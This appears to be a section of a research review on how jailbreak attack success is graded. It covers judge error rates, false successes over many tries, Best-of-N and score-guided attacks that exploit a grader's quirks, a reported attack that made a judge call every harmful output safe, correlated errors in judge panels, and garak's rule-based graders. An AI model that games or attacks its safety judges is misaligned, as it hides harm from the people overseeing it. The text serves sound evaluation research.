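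More recent evidence on prompted judges comes from *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. Its labelled set has 859 answers from 12 target models under ten attacks. On these, its panel of judges missed 16.4% of the harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones as harmful. That is clearly better than guessing but still poor. The benchmark's developers had also picked this panel as the best of several candidates on the same labels.

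But those error rates can't apply to the benchmark's main results. A panel that flags 37.9% of harmless answers and a larger share of harmful ones would produce an ASR of at least 37.9%, even if no answer were harmful. The benchmark's reported ASR is 18.65%, so the panel must have flagged a much smaller share of harmless answers there than in its test, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals. Distribution shift can also make a grader look worse in tests than it is in use.

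### How many of the flagged answers were harmful?

The preprint of *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives inconsistent figures for its labels. It reports 1,437 harmful answers ("78%") and 5,205 harmless ones ("22%"), but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total, so the percentages seem to have been swapped. The preprint also says that the number of answers falls with each step up the scale from 1 to 5. The top three ratings can then hold at most three-fifths of the answers, so the harmful share can't be 78%. The abstract of the version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, repeats the total but doesn't give the split.

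If only 22% of the labelled answers were harmful, then nearly four in five of the StrongREJECT grader's flags were false. This finding holds even though the team chose hard cases, because precision concerns only flagged answers, which are the ones the team labelled. The figure depends on the mix of attacks and target models, and would differ for another grader. Even so, it is a stronger reason than the coin-flip comparison to distrust a high ASR.

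The team corrected each ASR by multiplying it by the precision, the share of flags that were right. With a precision of 22%, for example, a reported ASR of 90% would become about 20%. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack, which relies on a very large number of tries, had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction can only lower a rate, because the team didn't label any of the answers that the first grader had judged harmless. The corrected rates therefore leave out the harmful answers that this grader missed.

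### False successes over many tries

Best-of-N fell so far because of how researchers usually count successes. They treat a request as broken if the grader flags any one of the answers to it. If the grader wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, and the target model gives K harmless answers to a request, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − (1 − f)ᴷ

With a false positive rate of 1%, a judge that sees harmless answers from 100 independent tries has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of labeling at least one of them harmful. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

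| Tries per request | False positive rate 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A grader with a specificity of 99.9% would be excellent in any ordinary test, but at 10,000 tries its verdicts are worthless under this rule. Grading the answers again won't remove false flags caused by features of the answers themselves.

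The calculation assumes that false flags are independent, but in practice they probably cluster. Answers to the same request resemble each other, so a grader may raise many false flags on some requests and none on others. If all the false flags fell on a tenth of the requests, the false ASR couldn't exceed 10%, however many tries the attack made. The figures in the table are therefore upper limits for a given average false positive rate.

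More tries also produce more real successes. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and the grader flagged at least one answer to 83% of them. A published comparison had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model. The graders weren't identical, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that repetition alone can produce most of an elaborate attack's apparent success. It's unclear how much of the 83% was real, especially as many of the requests weren't very harmful.

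### Requiring several flagged answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag independently has a 22% chance of being right, the chance that the target model produced at least one harmful answer rises from 22% with one flag to 71% with five and 92% with ten. In the audit, a single flag from Best-of-N was very weak evidence of harm, and that attack needed considerably more flags than others to reach the same confidence.

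A tester could count a request as broken only after a minimum number of flags. With a false positive rate of 1% and 100 independent tries, requiring two flags would lower the false ASR from 63% to 26%. Requiring three would lower it to 8%, and requiring five to 0.3%.

The rule also misses real successes when they are rare. Suppose a target model gives a harmful answer on 1% of tries and the grader is perfect. An attacker with 100 tries would get at least one harmful answer 63% of the time, but a three-flag rule would report an ASR of 8%. The minimum number of flags also has to grow with the number of tries, since 10,000 harmless answers would produce about 100 false flags at the same error rate. If the target model keeps giving the same harmless answer and the grader keeps flagging it, the extra flags add no information.

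People can avoid these problems by reading the flagged answers themselves. One confirmed harmful answer shows that the attack succeeded on a request, so in a test of 100 requests a person may have to read only a few hundred answers, even if the attack made a million tries. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target model and attack. Reading a sample of flagged answers from each combination gives an estimate of at least the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful.

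### Attacks that use a grader's score as their goal

An attack that makes many attempts exploits the grader's mistakes by accident. Other attacks use the grader's score to decide what to try next, which selects directly for those mistakes. A score reflects an answer's real harmfulness plus some error, so a search for high scores will find answers where either part is high. If the two parts are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, then on average half of any gain in the score is error.

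*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a system that automatically rewrote prompts to get higher scores from a judge. The judge gave extra weight to certain keywords, so the system began adding a standard preamble full of those words to every explanation. Its scores rose, although the preamble added no content.

The evidence that safety attacks do the same is weaker. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, JailJudge's lowest AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.48, was for an attack that uses a grader's score in this way. The paper also found that human ratings of harm didn't rise as attacks progressed, and suggests that the attacks were fitting the graders' quirks. But then the graders' scores should have risen, and they didn't rise consistently either. The selection of answers may have hidden a rise in both, because every labelled answer, even from the early stages of an attack, had already passed the StrongREJECT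 cutoff, which left less room for improvement.

The comparison between attacks also has a flaw. The paper lists PAIR, one of the five methods, among those that work without feedback from a judge, but also describes it as using such feedback.

Benchmark designers have tried to prevent the problem by using one grader to guide an attack and another to score the result. *JailbreakBench* bars submitted attacks and defences from using its official judge. Mazeika and colleagues provide a second classifier for use during attacks, with a different base model and half the training data. On their roughly 600 labelled answers, the second classifier made 51 errors and the official one made 41, with 26 in common. They conclude that the two are distinct enough, but if the errors were independent, only three or four would be shared. The official classifier also misjudges about half of the answers that the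 second one gets wrong, so an attack that exploits the second has a good chance of inflating the official success rate too.

In a related test, Chouldechova and colleagues collected repeated answers from Llama 2 to each request and picked the most promising one, using either the judge used for the reported result or a separate scorer. Using the separate scorer lowered the ASR only modestly. That could mean most of the successes were real, or that the two graders had the same weaknesses, since their developers had trained them in the same way on similar data.

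Attacks on the judge itself can also hide harmful outputs. Eiras and colleagues got one judge to classify 100% of harmful outputs as safe, which would make the measured attack success rate zero.

### Sorting requests by how hard they are to grade

*A Coin Flip for Safety* offers a score for how far several graders agree on an answer, which a tester can calculate without human labels. If p is the share of graders that call the answer harmful, the Judge Concordance score is

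S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The score is 0 when the graders split evenly and 1 when they all agree, taking 0 × log₂ 0 as 0. With four graders, a single dissenter lowers the score from 1 to 0.19.

The graders can be wrong even when the score is high. For several requests in the audit, the four graders were almost unanimous and mostly wrong. A low score still helps pick out answers that a person should read, but a tester who reads only those will miss the mistakes that all the graders make.

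The team also collected 971 of these difficult answers, on which at most one of the four graders matched the human label, into a set called JudgeStressTest. To check whether the difficulty was general, they held out each grader in turn and selected answers using only the other three. When all three were wrong, the held-out grader's accuracy was as low as 17%. When exactly one was right, the held-out grader's accuracy was between 34% and 45%. If the graders were flipping coins, these figures would stay near 50%, because each flip would be independent of the others. The graders instead seem to respond to the same misleading features, so adding more of them to a panel may not help.

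For their other set, ReliableBench, the team did the opposite, ranking the 100 requests by the graders' average accuracy and keeping the top 41, which raised that average to 70%. Some of those requests probably ranked high by luck, so accuracy on new answers to them is likely to be lower. Removing hard requests also narrows what the benchmark measures. If graders struggle with subtle propaganda and the benchmark leaves it out, you can't tell from a good result whether the target model will write it.

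JudgeStressTest is also a biased way to compare graders, because the team chose answers that the original four graders failed on. Those four will therefore score badly, and a new grader could beat them just by making different mistakes. A fair comparison would also need answers that were not selected for difficulty.

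## Does a panel of judges beat a single judge?

A panel of judges is usually more accurate than its average member, but often no better than its best one. Combining verdicts cancels mistakes that the judges don't share, but language models make many of the same mistakes. The most careful measurements come from tasks other than safety grading, and the limited evidence on safety data is consistent with them.

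### The jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about juries that still supplies the main argument for panels. Suppose every judge is right with the same probability p, that p is above one half, and that the judges make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. With three judges, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

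p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.512 and exactly two are right with probability 0.384, so a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. With five such judges, the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and with nine, 98.0%.

Both of the theorem's conditions can fail. If each judge is right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy. Three judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time. Accuracy can fall below half on hard answers from attacked models, where the HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time on one group. The other condition, independence, fails much more widely.

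### Early results with panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three smaller models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. On three sets of questions, the panel's majority vote agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did, with a kappa of 0.763 against 0.627 on the first set. The panel cost between a seventh and an eighth as much to run as GPT-4.

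Some of GPT-4's deficit came from its prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected that it was using outside knowledge when it only had to compare two texts. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on the first set to 0.725, about level with GPT-3.5 but still below the panel.

The panel's error also varied less from model to model. On harder questions that required several searches, the gap between the panel's accuracy score for a model and the human score had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across models, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the judge whose gap varied most.

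Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran a similar test in safety grading. They combined the judges from their apology experiment into three panels and compared each panel's majority with human verdicts on which of two answers was safer. Single judges agreed with people 62% to 71% of the time, and the panels 70% to 71%. The panel of five smaller models improved most on its members, reaching 70%, one point above its best member and more than four points above its members' average.

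For another panel, they chose judges whose biases might offset each other. Llama 3 70B favoured whichever answer came first, Claude 3 Sonnet favoured the second by a similar amount, and Command R Plus was fairly robust to most irrelevant features. This panel was the least sensitive of the three panels to such features, but apologies and the order of the answers still swayed it. The effect of apologies is unsurprising because two of the three judges, a majority, favoured them. In the tests with near-identical pairs, Llama's net preference for the apologetic copy was 66% and Claude's was 46%. Balancing that bias requires judges that lean the other way, and only one of the eleven clearly did. The researchers also picked the members using the same measurements they then used to score the panel, so its advantage may be smaller on new answers.

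### How the voting rule sets the direction of error

Instead of taking a majority vote, a tester can count an answer as harmful if any judge flags it, or only if all of them do. The table shows how each rule performs with three independent judges, each with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The last two columns give the expected attack success rate (ASR) when 5% or 50% of the answers are truly harmful.

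| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | ASR, true rate 5% | ASR, true rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.800 | 0.900 | 13.5% | 45.0% |
| Any of the three flags it | 0.992 | 0.729 | 30.7% | 63.2% |
| A majority flags it | 0.896 | 0.972 | 7.1% | 46.2% |
| All three flag it | 0.512 | 0.999 | 2.7% | 25.7% |

When 5% of the answers are harmful, the same three sets of verdicts can produce an ASR of 2.7% or 30.7%, depending on the rule used to combine them. The majority rule comes closest in both columns, but it still overstates the lower true rate and understates the higher one. With real graders, the results can differ by a similar ratio. The eight graders that Wan and colleagues compared gave 1.0% under the strictest rule and 11.7% under the loosest.

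The best voting rule depends on which mistake is worse. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) describes panels that accept code only if every judge approves it. Any one judge can therefore block the code, which suits a safety check before release. When an attack is tried many times, false flags accumulate, so the panel needs to count an answer as a success only if every judge flags it. If a target model gives 100 independent harmless answers to one request, the majority rule in the table has a 94% chance of producing at least one false success. Requiring all three judges to flag an answer lowers that chance to 10%.

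*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict rule of this kind, but with one model answering three questions instead of three models. GPT-5.4 mini rates how fully an answer complies, how relevant it is, and how much of a list of harmful details it contains. An answer counts as a success only if it passes all three thresholds. On 600 answers that people labelled, this grader flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones but missed 23.6% of the harmful ones overall and a third of those in biology.

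The misses affect the leaderboard's main count, which is the number of attacks that are universal in a subject area, meaning they succeed on at least 75% of the requests there. With the error rates above, an attack that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average, below the threshold. Timm and colleagues used the grader's verdicts to balance much of their labelled sample between successes and failures, so the miss rate for very strong attacks could be different. Still, the count is more likely to be too low than too high.

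MLCommons, the consortium behind the jailbreak benchmark in the previous section, took the opposite approach. The panel for its general safety benchmark, described in *AILuminate* (2025), combines safety classifiers fine-tuned for the benchmark with general-purpose models given written prompts. MLCommons picked the combination that missed the fewest harmful answers and gave the most repeatable results. It keeps the models and the voting rule secret because a developer could otherwise use the panel to filter its model's answers and earn a perfect score without having a perfectly safe model.

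The published error rates show the downside of that choice. MLCommons reports that the panel in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark missed 17.1% of harmful answers and flagged 29.7% of harmless ones. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports rates of 16.4% and 37.9%, and confirms that its developers tuned the panel to keep misses low while accepting more false alarms. The criterion also makes a harmful verdict more likely. For most kinds of harm, an answer counts as harmful if it either endorses the harmful act or gives usable help with it, whereas FAR.AI's grader requires an answer to meet all of its conditions. Because the panels' members are secret, outsiders can't check whether either panel beats its best member.

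*AILuminate* argues that false alarms do limited damage to its grades, because each grade compares a model's rate of harmful answers with that of a reference model that the same panel graded. But dividing the two rates doesn't remove the error. Suppose the reference gives harmful answers 1% of the time and another model does so 4% of the time. If the panel catches 90% of harmful answers but also flags 5% of harmless ones, the measured rates would be 5.9% and 8.4%. The second model would appear to give harmful answers 1.4 times as often as the reference instead of four times as often, and its grade would be "Good" instead of "Poor".

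### Why correlated errors matter

Averaging several judges' scores removes less error when the judges tend to err together. Suppose each judge's error has variance s², every pair of judges has an error correlation of r, and there are k judges. The variance of their average is

s² × (r + (1 − r)/k)

If the judges' errors are independent, the average score of k judges has variance s²/k, where s² is the variance of a single judge's score, so nine judges reduce the variance to a ninth. If the errors of each pair of judges have a correlation of r = 0.4, nine judges reduce the variance only to 47% of s², and adding more judges can never bring it below 40%.

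The same formula gives a panel's effective number of votes, which is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges with r = 0.4 are worth 2.1 votes, and an unlimited number would be worth 1/r, or 2.5.

Using a panel does not reduce a bias that all its judges share, just as having one judge grade the same answers repeatedly does not reduce that judge's bias.

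In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored other models' diagnoses. They agreed so closely that using the mean or the median of their scores made little difference. Yet the panel was consistently stricter than groups of human experts. The researchers found this by comparing the panel with 300 expert scores, and the judges' agreement alone would not have revealed it.

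### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent the judges on a panel are. The panel had nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Three of the four tasks test language inference. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Each of these three tasks has 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled, and the most common human label counts as correct. In the fourth task, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two chatbot answers.

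For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. On MNLI the correlation averaged 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. The table gives the results for all four tasks. Its last column comes from a simulation for each task in which the judges had the same error rates but erred independently.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best judge's accuracy | Panel's accuracy if independent |
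|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel scored 7 to 22 points below what independent judges would achieve, and it never clearly beat its best member. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. Even when all nine gave the same label, as they did on 319 items, they were wrong on 29 (9.1%), compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

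Models could make the same errors because some items are hard for everyone, even if the models are not otherwise similar. To allow for this, the MNLI simulation grouped items by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

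Kohli then tried to make the judges more independent, with little success:

- Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature left the panel at 2.15 to 2.17 votes.
- Asking the judges to reason before answering lowered it to 1.94 votes and cut accuracy to 69.2%.
- Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered it to 1.93 votes. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.
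- Five judges already gave 1.96 votes on average, so the last four added about a fifth of a vote.

Removing one judge raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI in six of the nine possible cases, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points.

Better weighting barely helped either. One method gives accurate judges more weight, which requires human labels. Another, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent judges, and on MNLI Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain majority vote. A third method, which also used the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

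The 9.1% figure shouldn't be applied directly to safety grading. Kohli drew equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human disagreement, so contested items are common in the sample. On those items, a "wrong" verdict may just be a minority reading. In most safety tests, a large share of the answers are plain refusals, which judges rarely get wrong.

### The same measurement on safety data

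Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran the nearest equivalent with safety labels in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* They first repeated the language-inference tests with 32 judges and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes, no more than Kohli's nine judges had. They then had a different set of 32 judges label 1,000 online comments, each already rated by at least 50 people, as toxic or not. Measured against the human majority, these judges had only 1.68 effective votes, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.58.

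This sample also contains many borderline cases, because Li and colleagues chose comments evenly across the range from those that few people called toxic to those that nearly everyone did. Toxicity also differs from harm.

When judging answers to harmful requests, the two HarmBench classifiers shared 26 errors. The published error counts give an error correlation of 0.53, so together the two are worth 1.3 independent votes. This is a small check, and the two are probably more alike than most pairs because the same team trained them in the same way. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders from different developers also tended to fail on the same answers.

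*ShallowDefend* (2026) compared several jailbreak judges on the same answers and found that every pair's verdicts were positively but only moderately correlated. This doesn't show how often the judges make the same errors. Two perfect judges would always agree without sharing any errors, and two poor judges could often disagree but still make many of the same mistakes. Measuring effective votes therefore requires human labels. A tester who already has a few hundred labels for checking a single judge can also use them to calculate the panel's error correlations.

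### Comparison with the average judge and the best judge

Studies that favour panels often use different comparisons from studies that criticise them. The table compares each panel with both its average member and its best member.

| Test | Measure | Average member | Best member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verga and colleagues, Natural Questions | Kappa | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| Verga and colleagues, TriviaQA | Kappa | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
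| Verga and colleagues, HotpotQA | Kappa | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, five smaller judges | Agreement | 65.6% | 69% | 70% |
| Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, three balanced judges | Agreement | 67.7% | 71% | 70% |
| Kohli, MNLI | Accuracy | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |

The panel beats its average member in every row, by two to five points on the percentage measures. It improves little on its best member, which the other members can outvote. It beats the best member in four rows and loses in two, always by a small margin. On Kohli's other three tasks it lost by more, 2.5 to 6.5 points.

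Comparing a panel with the best single judge is fair only if a tester can identify that judge in advance, and the best judge can change with the dataset. In the tests by Verga and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku was the best panel member on two sets of questions and Command R on the third. In Kohli's tests, Qwen3-32B led on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Kohli also picked each winner on the same items used to score it, which slightly inflates the winner's score, but luck can't explain a lead of 6.5 points over 1,000 items.

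There is some evidence that safety graders rank similarly across datasets. Mu compared graders on two human-labelled sets, and on both JADES came first, StrongREJECT second and HarmBench's grader third. A grader's accuracy is less consistent than its rank, and the HarmBench classifier's fell from 93% on one benchmark to 78% on another.

A tester doesn't need many human labels to find a good judge. Suppose one judge is right 92% of the time, another is right 90% of the time, and exactly one of them is right on 8% of the answers. With 300 labels, the measured gap between them has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the tester might well pick the wrong one, but that would lower accuracy by only two points. The tester could easily rule out a judge that was ten points worse.

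A panel is therefore most useful to a tester who has no labels for the answers being judged. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's single judges differed by nine points, and a tester choosing without labels could have picked the worst one. All three of their panels came within a point of the best judge. A tester who has labels should usually find the strongest judge and add others only if the panel does better than that judge alone.

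Choosing judges that differ from one another can make a panel slightly more accurate. Li and colleagues checked every possible panel of five or seven judges from their pool of 32. On all four of their tasks, the panel made up of the most accurate individual judges was never the best. Replacing one or two of its members with less accurate but less similar judges raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The search relied on human labels for the same items, so the gain may be smaller on new items. Li and colleagues also show that a more varied panel can have a larger error, so variety alone is a poor basis for choosing a panel.

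### Sending disagreements to people

When judges disagree, the majority answer is more likely to be wrong and to need human review. In Kohli's MNLI test, the panel's majority was right on 90.9% of the unanimous items but only 63.1% of the disputed ones. The 681 disputed items contained about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. If people had settled all of them correctly, accuracy would have risen from 72% to 97%, but they would have had to read two-thirds of the test. They would also have missed the 29 or so errors on unanimous items.

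The method works better when most answers are easy to grade. Wan and colleagues' eight graders disagreed on only 112 of 1,040 answers, so a person would have had to read 11% of them. Using the human labels for those 112 and the graders' verdicts for the rest would give 49 harmful answers in total, an ASR of 4.7%, compared with 4.6% from the human labels alone.

That near-perfect result is partly due to errors that offset each other. The published counts imply that one to four of the ten answers that all eight graders flagged were harmless, and that all eight missed up to three harmful answers. The variety of graders, which included a phrase list and a moderation filter, also helped. Three similar judges would disagree less often and share more of their mistakes.

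Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use one judge's confidence, instead of disagreement between judges, to decide whether to accept a verdict. They prompt the judge several times, each time with sample verdicts from a different person, and measure its confidence by how much the resulting verdicts agree. If a cheap judge's confidence is below a threshold, the item goes to a stronger judge. If the strongest judge isn't confident either, the system gives no verdict, and a tester could send the item to a person.

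The thresholds come from a calibration set of human labels. The method starts with only the most confident verdicts and lowers the threshold step by step. At each step it calculates an upper limit on how often the judge disagrees with people, and it stops before that limit exceeds the tester's chosen maximum. Because the method uses an upper limit and not just the observed rate, it can guarantee, with a probability of say 90%, the chosen level of agreement.

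Jung and colleagues tested the method on summaries with a target of 90% agreement. It met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, but gave a verdict on only 56% of the items. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever it gave them a probability of at least 90% covered 90% of the items, but met the target in only 42% of the splits. On chatbot conversations, the full method exceeded 80% agreement while covering 79% of the items, and models cheaper than GPT-4 supplied 88% of those verdicts.

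These tests concern which of two texts people prefer, and the guarantee would need changes for safety grading. It covers overall agreement, but when harmful answers are rare, overall agreement is high even for a judge that flags nothing. The tester would have to set separate limits for "harmful" and "harmless" verdicts. Tight limits need many labels. For example, guaranteeing less than 1% disagreement with 90% probability takes at least 230 labelled items, even if the judge gets every one right. The guarantee also assumes that the calibration set resembles the answers the judge will grade, so a new attack can invalidate it.

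Neither approach flags an answer for human review when every judge is confidently wrong, for example when they all accept a harmful answer disguised as a story. To find such errors, people have to read a random sample of the answers on which the judges agree. If someone reads 100 of the answers that the whole panel called harmless and finds no mistakes, up to 3% of all such answers could still be harmful. In a test with a reported ASR of 2%, the panel could have missed more harmful answers than it caught.

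## When can fixed rules and program checks do the grading?

A fixed rule can replace a judge when harm leaves a definite trace, such as a known passage of text in an answer or a missing file on a server. It does much worse when recognizing harm requires interpreting the answer. Some rule-based graders infer harm from the answer's wording, usually from the absence of a refusal phrase. Others test for the harmful result, for example by inspecting the files after an AI agent (a language model that can operate software) finishes its task.

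A program always gives the same verdict on the same answer, so repeated grading adds no variance and all of the grader's error is bias.

### Matching refusal phrases

When Zou and colleagues introduced the AdvBench requests in 2023, they graded answers with a list of refusal phrases. This method produces a false negative when an answer begins "I'm sorry, I know this is a sensitive subject" and then gives full instructions, because the apology makes it count as a refusal. If an answer refuses in words that aren't on the list, such as "That's a line I won't cross", it counts as a successful attack, which is a false positive.

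Mazeika and colleagues tested graders on three sets of awkward answers whose correct verdicts they knew in advance. The table shows how often each grader was right.

| Answers | Correct verdict | Phrase list | GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse at first, then comply | Success | 45% | 89% |
| Random harmless paragraphs | Failure | 28% | 100% |
| Harmful, but answer a different request | Failure | 35% | 79% |

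The phrase list was right less than half the time on every set. It can reject a harmless paragraph only if the paragraph contains one of the listed phrases.

The attack success rate (ASR) measured with the list also changed by up to 30% depending on how much text the target model was allowed to write, probably because a longer answer has more room for a listed phrase, for instance in a closing warning. Mazeika and colleagues therefore fixed the limit at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every model.

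Phrase lists also go out of date. Garak, a widely used open-source program that runs many attacks on a model and grades the answers, has a list drawn from ChatGPT refusals in the conversations used to train Vicuna, a 2023 chatbot. A newer model that refuses with different wording will look more vulnerable than it is. Garak now also offers a trained refusal classifier.

### Rules and judges on the same scan

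Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured how much garak's results depend on its graders, 82% of which are rules. They ran 25 attack categories against three target models (Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5 mini), with up to 100 prompts per category, and repeated each scan three times. They then graded the same answers with both garak's default graders and a Grok-4.1 judge that used one general rubric for every category.

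The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of answers in six. In one of those six, Misleading, the graders gave opposite verdicts on 97% of answers. Erez and colleagues call all six near-random, but random verdicts would not differ that often, so at least one grader must have been consistently wrong in the Misleading category.

To check which grader was right, GPT-5.2 labeled the answers in the 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. Averaged over the categories, the default graders agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% of answers, while Grok agreed with it on 89%. Two other judges, GPT-4o and Phi-4, agreed with it on 85% and 82%. A majority vote of all three judges agreed with it on 88%, one point below Grok alone.

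"Accuracy" here means agreement with another language model, the verifier. To check the verifier, the paper's first author labelled 200 answers. The verifier matched 93% of these labels (κ = 0.85), with ten false positives and four false negatives. If that 7% error rate holds for the whole set, Grok's agreement with the first author must lie between 82% and 96%, and the default graders' between 65% and 79%. Grok would still be ahead, by between 3 and 31 points.

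Replacing only some of the default graders with a language-model judge worked slightly better than replacing them all. Erez and colleagues swapped in the judge one category at a time, starting where it helped most. The first few swaps raised accuracy from 72% to 82% for an extra $0.15 per scan. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 swaps, then fell to 89.3% when the judge graded everything, at an extra cost of $5.25. The 0.6-point difference is small, and they chose the order using the same labels they used for scoring. The cost saving is clearer, because one category with very long prompts used nearly half of the judge's input.

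They also put a band around each ASR by adding and subtracting the judge's error rate, as measured against the verifier. The widest bands are ±33 points. These are worst-case bands because they assume that all of the judge's mistakes in a category go in the same direction.

### Which categories suit rules

By the paper's count, the default graders beat the judge in four categories. The table lists those four first, then five others that do more to explain the averages. Each figure is the share of verdicts that matched the verifier.

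| Category | Default grader | Grok-4.1 | GPT-4o | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV Spam Scanning | 100.0% | 97.8% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| ANSI Escape | 89.3% | 89.0% | 64.3% | 75.3% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 79.0% | 60.7% | 57.0% |
| TAP | 82.1% | 74.6% | 85.1% | 94.0% |
| Encoding | 71.7% | 73.7% | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% | 62.5% | 58.9% |
| Divergence | 37.0% | 100.0% | 98.1% | 75.9% |
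| MalwareGen | 20.7% | 95.3% | 96.0% | 86.3% |
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Average of all 22 | 72.4% | 89.3% | 85.3% | 82.0% |

Rules did best where success means producing particular text. In AV Spam Scanning, the attack is meant to make the model output a harmless standard test string that antivirus programs and spam filters recognise, so garak only has to search for that string. In ANSI Escape, garak similarly looks for control codes that can disrupt a terminal window. However, the rules beat Grok by only an answer or two in these two categories.

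Leak Replay is the only category where the rule beats the judge by a large margin. garak gives the model a passage from a book or newspaper with a word missing, or cut off partway, and checks whether the model supplies the original text. The rule can compare the answer with the original, while a judge has to recall the passage or guess. The verifier's prompt also lacked the original text and contained only the goal, the attack and the answer, so some of the rule's apparent errors in this category may be the verifier's.

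We can learn little about the task from the default grader's win over Grok on TAP. That grader, garak's refusal-phrase list, lost to the other two judges. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 67 answers, which would make its lead over Grok about five answers.

The MalwareGen figure comes from a rule that doesn't match the criterion. garak uses patterns that detect code in any programming language and counts any answer containing code as a successful attack. A model that responds to a request for malware with a harmless script therefore fails the test. garak's developers acknowledge in the documentation that the patterns favour recall over precision, and they invite better alternatives.

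The 2% on Misleading, where the model should reject a false claim, probably came from a trained model rather than a rule. garak's documentation lists a trained model as the default grader for this category and gives its accuracy as 95%, although the version tested may have used a different grader. A 2% result suggests reversed labels, or a grader that flags nearly every answer when nearly all are fine. Misleading and MalwareGen account for 45% of the gap between the default graders' average and Grok's, so the overall figure of 72% depends heavily on two badly matched graders.

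No grader reached 63% in the Topic category. Erez and colleagues suggest that when every grader does badly, the definition of success may be unclear. In the Encoding category, where the model has to decode a hidden message, the verifier accepted partial decoding as success, which led to four of its ten false positives. The 200 checked answers average eight per category, so the verifier may have been wrong on about half of the Encoding answers in the sample. A strict rule that correctly rejects a partial decoding would be marked wrong.

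### Comparing answers with known text

Text matching also works for longer passages. HarmBench grades its requests for copyrighted works by comparing the answer with the original. The program cuts both texts into overlapping chunks and turns each chunk into a hash, a short number calculated from the text. It uses a technique called MinHash, which keeps a small sample of the hashes from each text. The share of matching values then estimates how much the two texts overlap:

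overlap = chunks found in both texts / distinct chunks found in either text

Changing a few words lowers the overlap but doesn't remove it, so the program can still detect a slightly altered copy.

Mazeika and colleagues chose this method because a judge would struggle to tell a failed attempt to copy a song from a new song in the same style. The program counts only actual copying. For HarmBench's other requests, a clear attempt counts as a success even if the result doesn't work.

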